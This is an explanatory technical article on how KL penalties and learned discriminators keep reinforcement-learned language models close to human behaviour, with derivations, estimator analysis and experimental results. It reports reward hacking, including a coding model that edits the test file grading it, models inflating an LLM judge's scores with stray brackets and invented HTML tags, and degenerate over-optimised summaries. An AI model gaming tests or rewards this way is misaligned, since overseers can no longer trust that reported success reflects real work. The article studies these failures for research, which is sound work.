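# Keeping reinforcement-learned models close to human data: KL penalties and learned discriminators

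## Why reinforcement learning pulls a model away from human behaviour

Reinforcement learning scores a model's behaviour and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models usually apply it to a model that has already learned to imitate people. It tends to raise the score but also to move the model away from the human behaviour it started with, including in ways the score doesn't measure. Two methods work against this. One is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen earlier model. The other is a reward from a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell the first model's outputs from human ones.

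In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to condense Reddit posts into a few dozen words. They asked people to choose between pairs of summaries, fitted a scoring model to those choices, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the score. To find out how far they could optimise the score, they trained a series of summarisers against an early version of the scoring model, with varying degrees of restraint. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. Under heavier optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the scoring model predicted, and eventually they tended to prefer the summaries it scored lower.

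One of the heavily optimised models summarised a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics by describing a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" the hobby. Its summaries of a post about a broken fridge and another about a roommate's rent repeat the same style, including the phrase "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and the closing plea "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that the rough gist of each post survives, but the summaries read nothing like the human ones printed beside them.

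### What the score leaves free

The model under training is the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The reward is a score for the policy's actions. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models as proxies for what the designers want. The proxy reward is the number used in training. The true reward is the outcome the designers care about, and experimenters who can measure it often call it the gold reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways that leave the true reward flat or lower it. For example, in *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) rewarded a network for writing the text codes of drug-like molecules. The network could collect reward by repeatedly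 writing the one-letter molecule N or by writing a long row of carbon atoms, so they added penalties against both.

Language models usually go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first, which trains the model to predict human demonstrations token by token. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward then comes from a model of human preferences, as in the Reddit case. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as unit tests for code. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the standard form, which gives a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the known solution and 0 for any other. Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much the policy gains from changing an action's probability within one round of updates. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples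 several outputs for the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. PPO's limit applies from one version of the policy to the next, so many small steps can still take the model far from where it started.

The pull away from human behaviour is visible in the objectives themselves. With $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an output and $\pi$ for the policy, SFT and reinforcement learning maximise, respectively,

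$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{human data}}[\log \pi(y\mid x)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[R(x,y)].$$

The SFT objective uses human outputs, while the RL objective uses outputs from the policy, so human data affects the RL objective only through the reward $R$. Any property that $R$ does not measure can change during training. If a habit tends to accompany high scores, training strengthens it along with whatever earned the score. The objective also gives the policy no reason to keep its answers varied, because if two answers both earn full marks, the average reward is the same whether the policy gives both or only one.

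A learned reward adds a further problem. Stiennon and colleagues point out that their reward model had limited capacity and was trained on comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries. As the policy changes, it produces text outside that range, where the scores are least reliable, and training then selects whatever text the reward model overrates.

Jaques and colleagues measured how far a policy moves from human data when it is trained on reward alone. They trained a network on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then rewarded it for following rules of music theory. They scored the resulting melodies with a frozen copy of the original network. For the policy trained on the rules alone, the log-probabilities averaged −3.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.026 per action. Each of the 38 possible actions would have roughly that probability if the original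 network had no preference among them.

Some drift improves a model, and a constraint that prevented all drift would also have prevented the following gains. In the original melody network's output, 63% of notes were in stretches that repeated one note too often, and reinforcement learning cut this to almost zero. The well-trained summarisers of Stiennon and colleagues had also moved away from human text, and people preferred even the smaller one's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time.

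### Two ways to measure the distance

KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. For the policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model after SFT, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no", the reference model gives each 50%, and the policy gives "yes" 90%. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats. If the policy always writes "yes", the divergence is $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. If the policy always produces an output that the reference model produces 1% of the time, the divergence is $\ln 100$, about 4.6 nats.

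For a whole text the logarithms of the token ratios add up, so one can measure how far a policy has moved as a total per output or an average per token. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran some experiments with a target of 8 nats for 24-token continuations. That is a third of a nat per token, roughly the move from 50% to 90% in the example. The model that wrote "pls halp" reached 250 nats. Even over 48 tokens, the maximum length of a summary in that task, that is more than 5 nats per token.

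A discriminator starts from examples instead of probabilities. It is a classifier that receives a mixture of human outputs and policy outputs and learns to assign each one a probability of being human. The policy then earns reward for outputs that the classifier rates as likely human, and the classifier usually goes on training as the policy changes. With equal numbers of both kinds, the best possible discriminator gives an output the value

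$$D^*(y)=\frac{\rho(y)}{\rho(y)+\pi(y)},$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of human outputs. The value depends only on the density ratio, that is, on how much likelier the output is under one distribution than under the other. Stories offer a worked case. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, found that after reinforcement learning more than half of a model's stories had an ominous tone, against 10% of human stories. Take the share as exactly half, and let the discriminator see nothing but tone. An ominous story then gets $0.1/(0.1+0.5)$, or one in six, and any other story gets about 0.64. There is nothing wrong with an ominous story as such, and the low value reflects only how many of them the policy writes.

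### Five kinds of drift

"Drift" covers several changes that need different measurements. A policy can show one of them and be almost free of the others.

The simplest departure from human behaviour is a change in word choice. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The main cause was a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76% of the datasets audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin". However, use of these words grew at nearly the same relative rate in training samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply, and model outputs containing them were later found in data for supervised fine-tuning.

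Per-token KL is the natural measure here because it compares word probabilities directly, but it can be insensitive to changes in rare words. If "goblin" had gone from 1 to 2.75 tokens in every 100,000, the two-outcome formula would put the change at about 0.00001 nats per token, too small to notice on a training chart. OpenAI found the tic because users and staff complained and someone counted words.

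Drift can also change the structure of a whole output while each line looks ordinary. Damani and colleagues trained a model to repair faulty programs and rewarded it for passing unit tests. They prompted it to correct the code and leave the rest alone, and the human fixes in the dataset were mostly small edits, but the model started rewriting programs from scratch. The number of tokens inserted or deleted measures this kind of drift well. Stories needed a broader measure, so they had a language model label 200 of the trained model's stories on 15 features, such as genre, pacing and tone, and compared the share of stories with each label to the share among human stories. They measured the difference by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in share. For example, if an ominous tone is labelled simply as present or absent, shares of 50% and 10% give a distance of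 0.4. This kind of measure misses drift in any feature that isn't on the list.

A loss of variety becomes visible only across several outputs. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) studied models that add chords to a melody while a musician is still playing it. The reward mainly measured how well the chords fit the melody, and a few simple chords fit nearly any melody. One musician said a model trained this way "just keeps giving me the same two chords". Training included a penalty for playing one chord more than four times in a row, but a model can avoid it by alternating between two chords.

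Entropy is the usual measure of variety. A 50/50 choice has 0.69 nats of entropy, a 90/10 choice has 0.33, and a certain outcome has none. For chord sequences, Wu and colleagues used the Vendi score, which turns each sequence into a vector, tabulates the similarity of every pair of vectors, and takes the entropy of the table's normalised eigenvalues. Ten identical pieces give one non-zero eigenvalue and count as one pattern, while ten pieces with nothing in common give ten equal eigenvalues and count as ten.

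Over many steps, a policy can also reach situations that are missing from the human data, even if it behaves much like a person in each situation the data contain. A policy that makes an unhuman move in 1% of steps will make at least one in 63% of hundred-step runs, and that move may lead to a situation absent from the demonstrations. Wu and colleagues describe this problem in music, where a model trained only on published scores gets no practice in recovering from mistakes because the scores rarely contain any. Imitation alone can therefore cause this drift. Reinforcement learning gives the policy practice in recovery, but it can also steer the policy towards unfamiliar situations if they yield reward.

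The quantity to compare is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there over a whole run. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) writes it as

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi),$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. The factor $\pi(a\mid s)$ is what ordinary imitation compares. The sum carries the rest, namely how often the policy gets into state $s$ at all. Occupancy is a distribution and not a score, so measuring drift with it still requires some divergence between the policy's occupancy and the human one.

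Finally, some reward hacking looks normal locally. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model must translate six digits into a twelve-digit answer by a simple rule, but the automatic check covers only the last two digits. A response with a wrong beginning and a right ending has the proper format and gets the same reward as a correct one. Damani and colleagues used an arithmetic task in which the model returns two files, its solution and the test that will grade it, and is told to leave the test unchanged. A policy that edits the test still writes plausible code in the expected format. The researchers measured hacking as the average difference between the proxy reward, from the returned test file, and the gold reward, from the original test. This is the most direct measure, but it is possible only where someone can provide a trustworthy second check.

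### What "discriminator versus KL" bundles together

Researchers often present KL penalties and learned discriminators as rival methods. Switching from one to the other changes what the policy should resemble, how the difference is computed, and which objects are compared.

The KL penalty measures distance from a reference model, which is itself an imperfect imitation of people, as the melody network with its repeated notes was. In Damani and colleagues' story experiment, SFT on human stories moved the model further from the human feature distribution, because its stories lost coherence and fell into loops. Penalising distance from such a model also keeps the policy close to its faults. A discriminator can learn from human samples directly, but those samples are incomplete. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) points out that a finite set of demonstrations leaves most states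 of a large environment unvisited, and that a policy matching it exactly could never enter them. A reference model at least assigns a probability to every possible text. The target also need not be human. In the test-editing task, OpenAI's language model o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and a tenth of them contained the hack.

The choice of divergence determines which mismatches are penalised heavily. In the earlier example, where the policy always writes "yes" and the reference model is split evenly, the KL divergence from policy to reference is 0.69 nats. In the other direction it is infinite, because the policy gives no probability to something the reference model does half the time. Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models that SFT minimises the KL divergence from data to policy, which forces a model to cover everything in the data. The penalty in reinforcement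 learning uses the opposite direction and is far smaller for a policy that settles on a few responses. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the best-known discriminator method, corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, according to *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026). This is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is 0.22 nats in the example and can never exceed 0.69. The reward that Damani and colleagues chose corresponds to another bounded measure, the Vincze–Le Cam divergence.

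The comparison may be between single actions, whole outputs, or the states visited during a run. Damani and colleagues attribute their results partly to this difference in level, because KL constrains tokens while their discriminator judges complete outputs. That describes the computation correctly, but the per-token terms, summed over each text and averaged over the policy's own texts, equal the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole texts. This sum doesn't weight divergence by importance, so a nat from choosing different synonyms counts the same as a nat from editing the test. A discriminator can be more selective because its designers choose a feature map, which determines the parts or properties of an output it receives.

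| Choice | Usual KL penalty | GAIL | Damani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Reference model | Recorded demonstrations | Recorded demonstrations |
| Divergence | KL, from policy to reference | Jensen–Shannon | Vincze–Le Cam |
| Level | Tokens, summed over the output | State-action pairs over a run | Chosen features of whole outputs |

One could also train a discriminator on samples from the reference model, which would keep the target of the KL penalty and change only the other two choices. Without a control of this kind, when a discriminator beats a KL penalty, we can't tell which of the three differences was responsible. The two methods can also be combined, and Wu and colleagues and Damani and colleagues both use a KL penalty alongside the discriminator.

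### Two lines of descent

The KL penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward but is penalized for any deviation from a prior policy. Jaques and colleagues applied it to networks that generate melodies and molecules. Ziegler and colleagues used it in RLHF for language models in 2019, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a typical part of RLHF, meant to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. The penalty has become less common in RLVR, and Lambert lists several recent training recipes that omit it.

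Discriminators come from generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. These networks train a generator against a classifier that tries to tell the generator's samples from real data. In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon applied the idea to sequences of actions with GAIL, in which the expert's occupancy measure takes the place of the real data (*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, 2018). According to Wu and colleagues, such methods had mostly fallen out of favour once large language models arrived. Wu's team returned to these methods after finding a KL constraint too weak to stop the repeated chords.

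## Setting up a KL penalty to a reference model

A KL penalty subtracts from the reward a cost for distance from the reference model. For each prompt $x$, training then maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference model. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and the reference model answers correctly 1% of the time. A policy that always answers correctly then has a divergence of 4.6 nats. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 0.46, well below the 0.99 gain in reward. At $\beta=1$ the penalty is 4.6, and the policy scores better if it stays close to the reference model and remains mostly wrong.

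### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives by rewriting it as a single divergence. Multiply the reference model's probability for each output by $\exp(R/\beta)$, then divide by the total, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Solving this equation for $R$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

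$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The policy affects only the last term, and that term is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta=1$ the exponential factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74, which normalise to about 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. The average reward rises from 0.4 to 1.02, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.34 nats. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor for C is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and C gets 99.99% of the probability. The divergence is then 2.3 nats, almost the largest possible with this reference model.

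The normalising constant disappears when we compare two outputs:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) use this ratio to explain why policies lose variety even with a KL penalty. At $\beta=0.001$, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the optimal policy in effect gives a single answer. If two answers earn the same reward, as two correct solutions do in RLVR, their odds stay the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. A correct method that the reference model rarely uses therefore remains rare relative to its usual one. GX-Chen and colleagues correct for this by raising the reward of good answers with low reference probability.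 If B and C were both correct, C would need an extra reward of $\ln 2\approx0.69$ at $\beta=1$ to become as likely as B.

### From tokens to whole outputs

The objective concerns whole outputs, but a language model works token by token. The two levels are consistent because, as noted earlier, the per-token terms add up. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write the sum as

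$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The average runs over texts that the policy itself writes, so an early token affects the penalty at every later position. Suppose policy and reference both open with "Yes" or "No" equally often, agree completely after "Yes", and diverge by 2 nats after "No". The total is 1 nat, none of it from the opening word. The policy could still reduce the total by opening with "Yes" more often. A gradient that treats each token's penalty separately misses this.

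### Which reference model, and whether to reset it

Reinforcement learning usually starts from the SFT model that also serves as the reference, so the KL divergence starts at zero. Designers can instead train a separate model purely to imitate people and use it as the reference.

An overconfident reference model can make a poor anchor even if it is accurate on average. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this in a control task with continuous actions. The experiment fixed the reference policy's average action at one that achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and varied only the spread of actions around it. As the spread shrank towards zero, the KL terms and gradients exploded and the returns deteriorated. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $d$ apart, the KL divergence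 is $d^2/2\sigma^2$, so it grows rapidly as $\sigma$ shrinks. With $d=0.1$, reducing $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the divergence from 0.5 to 50 nats. A model fitted to a small set of demonstrations can easily become this narrow.

Most recipes keep the reference model frozen for the whole run. Some replace it at intervals with the current policy, which limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move. Each round multiplies the probabilities by $\exp(R/\beta)$ again, so the optimum after $i$ rounds is the same as with a frozen reference and a coefficient of $\beta/i$. In the A, B and C example, ten rounds at $\beta=1$ would raise the probability of C to 99.99%.

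*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares resetting the reference with keeping it frozen on the Reddit summarisation task. A larger reward model both labelled the training comparisons and judged the results. With resets, a model of 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, against 62.2% with a frozen reference. A different model of 1.5 billion parameters gained nothing (82.0% against 82.5%). For the smaller model, no fixed $\beta$ matched the resets, although the optimal policies are mathematically the same. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path of training. Long rounds led to regions where small changes in the model's weights barely affect the reward, and the reward model was also more accurate there. However, these win rates don't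 measure how close the summaries are to human text, and nothing holds the policy near human text when its reference keeps moving.

### Which direction of the divergence

The usual penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is called reverse KL, and the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, is called forward KL. As the yes-or-no example showed, forward KL penalizes a policy far more heavily than reverse KL does when the policy stops doing something the reference model often does. Other divergences, such as chi-squared, can replace KL.

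With forward KL the best policy has another form, which Tang and Munos give as

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-R(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the A, B and C example at $\beta=0.1$, this leaves A with 3.5% of the probability, while reverse KL leaves it about one chance in 70 million. However, C still gets 94.5%. At $\beta=1$ forward KL even favours C more than reverse KL does, with 0.51 against 0.37. People often describe forward KL as "mass covering", but GX-Chen and colleagues warn that this intuition comes from fitting a model to data and does not carry over to a penalty combined with a reward.

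The choice between the two directions of KL divergence may matter little when the policy stays close to the reference, because the two divergences are then nearly equal. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used one direction for chess and Go and the other for the board game Diplomacy, and did not find the exact form critical.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

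Nobody can sum over every possible output, so training software estimates the divergence from the tokens that the policy actually samples. Write $L=\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ for a sampled token. The common estimators, which John Schulman described in a blog post, are

$$K_1=L,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12L^2,\qquad K_3=e^{-L}-1+L.$$

In the earlier case, the policy outputs "yes" 90% of the time and the reference model 50%. $K_1$ is 0.59 when the policy outputs "yes" and −1.61 when it outputs "no", and its average is the true divergence, 0.37 nats. $K_3$ is 0.14 for "yes" and 2.39 for "no". It has the same average but is never negative, and in general it varies less from sample to sample. $K_2$ averages 0.28, so it underestimates the divergence here.

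But training needs the gradient of the divergence, and a correct estimate of the divergence can still yield a wrong gradient. The policy influences the divergence in two ways, because it sets the ratio for each output and also determines how often each output appears. For an unbiased estimator $K$ the gradient accordingly has two parts:

$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla K+K\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)\big].$$

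Subtracting the estimate from the reward computes only the $K\,\nabla\ln\pi$ part of the gradient, while adding it to the loss and differentiating computes only the $\nabla K$ part. For $K_1$, the $\nabla K$ part averages to zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1. Putting $K_1$ in the reward is therefore correct, but putting it in the loss adds noise and no penalty. $K_3$ in the loss gives the gradient of forward KL. $K_2$ is a poor estimate, but it gives the right gradient in the loss because differentiating $\tfrac12L^2$ produces $L\,\nabla\ln\pi$.

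| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | Correct gradient | No penalty on average, only noise |
| $K_2$ | Wrong gradient | Correct gradient for a single token |
| $K_3$ | Wrong gradient | Gradient of forward KL |

Tang and Munos found these errors in widely used open-source training libraries and in the published pseudocode of GRPO, which puts $K_3$ in the loss. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a weak penalty ($\beta=0.001$), $K_3$ in the loss and the correct gradient gave about the same reward at each distance from the reference. They also trained a model of the same size to match a 70-billion-parameter model, a task that starts with a large divergence. In that case the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while $K_3$ in the loss made little progress. Including each token's effect on later tokens reduced the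 divergence even faster.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found larger differences. They trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics with values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. $K_3$ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value, and $K_1$ in the loss made some runs unstable. $K_3$ in the loss was stable but scored lower than the correct version, $K_1$ in the reward. At $\beta=0.05$, the correct version scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions for one model, and 16% and 4% higher for the other. Part of this gap may arise because the same $\beta$ constrains the policy by different amounts under the two estimators, and a lower $\beta$ raised scores with both.

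$K_3$ in the loss is not stable for every kind of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports sudden spikes in the gradient of $K_3$ when training diffusion language models, and uses $K_2$ instead. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses $K_3$ for the reported value and $K_2$ for the gradient. All these results assume that the current policy generated the samples. If an older version generated them, the gradient of $K_2$ is biased too, though generally less than those of the other estimators.

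### Setting the strength

Ziegler and colleagues, whose target of 8 nats appeared above, let $\beta$ vary to reach it. At each update their controller calculates the relative error, limits it to 0.2 in either direction, and adjusts $\beta$:

$$e_t=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_t-D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

If the divergence $D_t$ is 12 nats, the relative error is 0.5, the limit reduces it to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. If the excess persists, $\beta$ doubles in about 35 updates. Lambert notes that runs with different random seeds then end at the same divergence, which makes them comparable. An early variant of PPO adjusted $\beta$ more coarsely, doubling or halving it around a target.

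Designers can also set a budget for the total divergence, in nats, and maximise reward within it. The best policy again has the form of $\pi^*$, with $\beta$ chosen so that the divergence equals the budget. For A, B and C, a budget of 0.34 nats corresponds to $\beta=1$. Rescaling the reward changes the effect of a fixed $\beta$ but not that of a budget. If every reward becomes ten times larger, $\beta=1$ has the effect that 0.1 had before. However, how strict a budget is depends on the length of the text. The 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for 24 tokens would leave only about 0.003 nats per token over 2,400 tokens.

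According to Lambert, recipes that still use the penalty have mostly returned to a small constant coefficient, such as the 0.05 in the open-source library Open Instruct. How small it can safely be depends on the reward. In Shah and colleagues' mathematics experiments, where a program checked the answers, lower values gave higher scores. With a learned reward, a low value lets the policy reach outputs that the reward model overrates. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty does not solve this problem if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are too common.

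### Adding human text to the objective

A reference model is an indirect route to human data, and one can also put the data into the objective. For InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions, the designers added the term

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining data}}[\ln\pi(x)],$$

which rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text. Its purpose, which Lambert quotes from the original paper, was "to fix the performance regressions on public NLP datasets". Pang and colleagues did something similar in 2024 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. DPO can succeed by making the worse answer less likely even if the better one also becomes less likely. An added likelihood term on the better answer prevents this.

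Like SFT, such a term penalises the policy for losing the ability to produce what people wrote. It does less to stop the policy from writing things people wouldn't, because it is calculated only on human text. A policy could predict web pages as well as ever and still write strangely in reply to a user. The KL penalty covers that case because it is calculated on the policy's own outputs.

### Bayesian inference or a brake on training

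Tomek Korbak, Ethan Perez and Chris Buckley treat the penalty as more fundamental than a safeguard. They read the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $\exp(R/\beta)$ as the likelihood, representing evidence from the reward, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Maximising the penalised objective is then variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior by minimising a KL divergence from it.

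They argue that without the penalty, if one output has the highest reward, the best policy produces only that output, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In their example, a model earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". It came to repeat the word as often as possible, although a single mention was enough for full reward. They think a language model should represent a whole distribution of texts, so an objective that leads to a single text is wrong, and the penalty corrects it.

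This reading separates the choice of a target distribution from the method for reaching it, such as reinforcement learning or filtering. In the A, B and C example at $\beta=1$, one could sample answers from the reference model and keep all the Cs, 37% of the Bs and 14% of the As. The remaining answers would follow $\pi^*$ exactly, without any training. Filtering discards about 73% of samples here, and far more when good answers are rare.

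Paul Christiano, a co-author of both early RLHF papers described above, disagreed in a reply. Christiano argued that an agent should usually choose the output that looks best, and saw no reason for that choice to be random. If designers want ten different samples, they can reward differences between samples, and staying close to web text is at most a shortcut to that variety. Christiano considered the penalty useful mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes, so that the reward model, and perhaps the people overseeing it, can keep up. Jacob Hilton had pointed out earlier in the discussion that many other methods could do the same.

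The disagreement is about whether staying close to the reference distribution is valuable in itself. Someone who expects feedback to become reliable can treat the KL penalty as temporary, but someone who doubts this has reason to keep it, since a posterior that combines a faulty reward with a human-like prior is still partly human-like. In the summarisation experiment, the policy did better when the reference was reset to follow it, which favours Christiano's account. However, that experiment did not test whether the results resembled human writing. In tasks that involve cooperating with people, resembling human behaviour can itself improve the outcome, as the Diplomacy experiments below show.

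### Current practice

Developers have largely stopped using the penalty for reasoning models and agents. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and the open Olmo models as 2025 examples trained on rule-based rewards without it. Lambert also cites GLM-5, whose developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and reports that Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no reference model. But Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2025 Kimi report as an example of keeping the penalty for stability, so the two accounts may concern different models. Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward for TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. Their final recipe sets $\beta$ to zero.

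One reason is that a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less to protect against. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained small models with either a rule-based reward for correct answers and formatting or a reward from a language model judge that was given the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on test problems. Gradient regularisation, their own alternative, penalises large gradients instead of using a reference model. This steers training towards regions where small changes in the weights have little effect on the reward.

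| Reward | Parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and did not help the larger one. With the judge, training without a penalty lowered the larger model's score from 37.5% to 1.9%, while training with one raised it to 55.5%. Models trained without the penalty had learned to get high rewards from the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. So dropping the penalty because a reward is "verifiable" makes sense only if the verifier is hard to exploit. The advantage of gradient regularisation also shows that a method can reduce reward hacking without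 keeping the policy close to any model of human behaviour.

A model trained with reinforcement learning tends to stay fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that among the many policies that solve a new task, training on the policy's own samples favours those with a small KL divergence from the original. The divergence also predicted how much of its earlier abilities a model lost, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. This tendency doesn't guarantee that a policy will stay close, and the "pls halp" summaries show how far one can move when the reward favours it.

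Long tasks have made it more urgent to also limit the distance between the policy being trained and the version that generated its samples. An agent may take dozens of turns to finish a task, and the trainer may update the model several times in that period. The programs used for generation and training can also calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. In the TMax experiments, instability was absent below five turns and increased beyond ten. Recent recipes therefore exclude tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the policy being trained and the version that generated them. This stabilises training but does not keep the model close to human data.

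A penalty to the reference model can also stabilize training on samples from older policies. When Shah and colleagues trained models on samples from policies 5 to 20 updates behind the current one, runs without a penalty became unstable, but a small penalty, with $K_1$ in the reward or $K_3$ in the loss, kept training stable. They note that regularly resetting the reference can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty, which again suggests that slower change is enough for stability.

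### Playing and driving with people

Anchoring a policy to human behaviour has worked best where the policy must deal with people who follow their own conventions. In games, the reward is the real outcome, so researchers can measure the benefit of following human conventions separately from the benefit of protection against a faulty reward.

Jacob and colleagues began with chess and Go, adding search to models trained to predict human moves. The search tries out continuations and weighs each move's estimated value against its probability under the human model. Earlier work shows that this approximately maximises value with a KL penalty. In chess, a model of players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted their moves 53.2% of the time alone and 54.3% with search. In Go, search raised accuracy on professional games from 57.8% to 58.5%. Strong players plan ahead, and a little search that stays close to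 their style predicts their moves better than imitation alone. The models with search also won more than 85% of games against those without it. When the human model had too little weight, the advantage in prediction disappeared, and chess accuracy fell to 52.4%.

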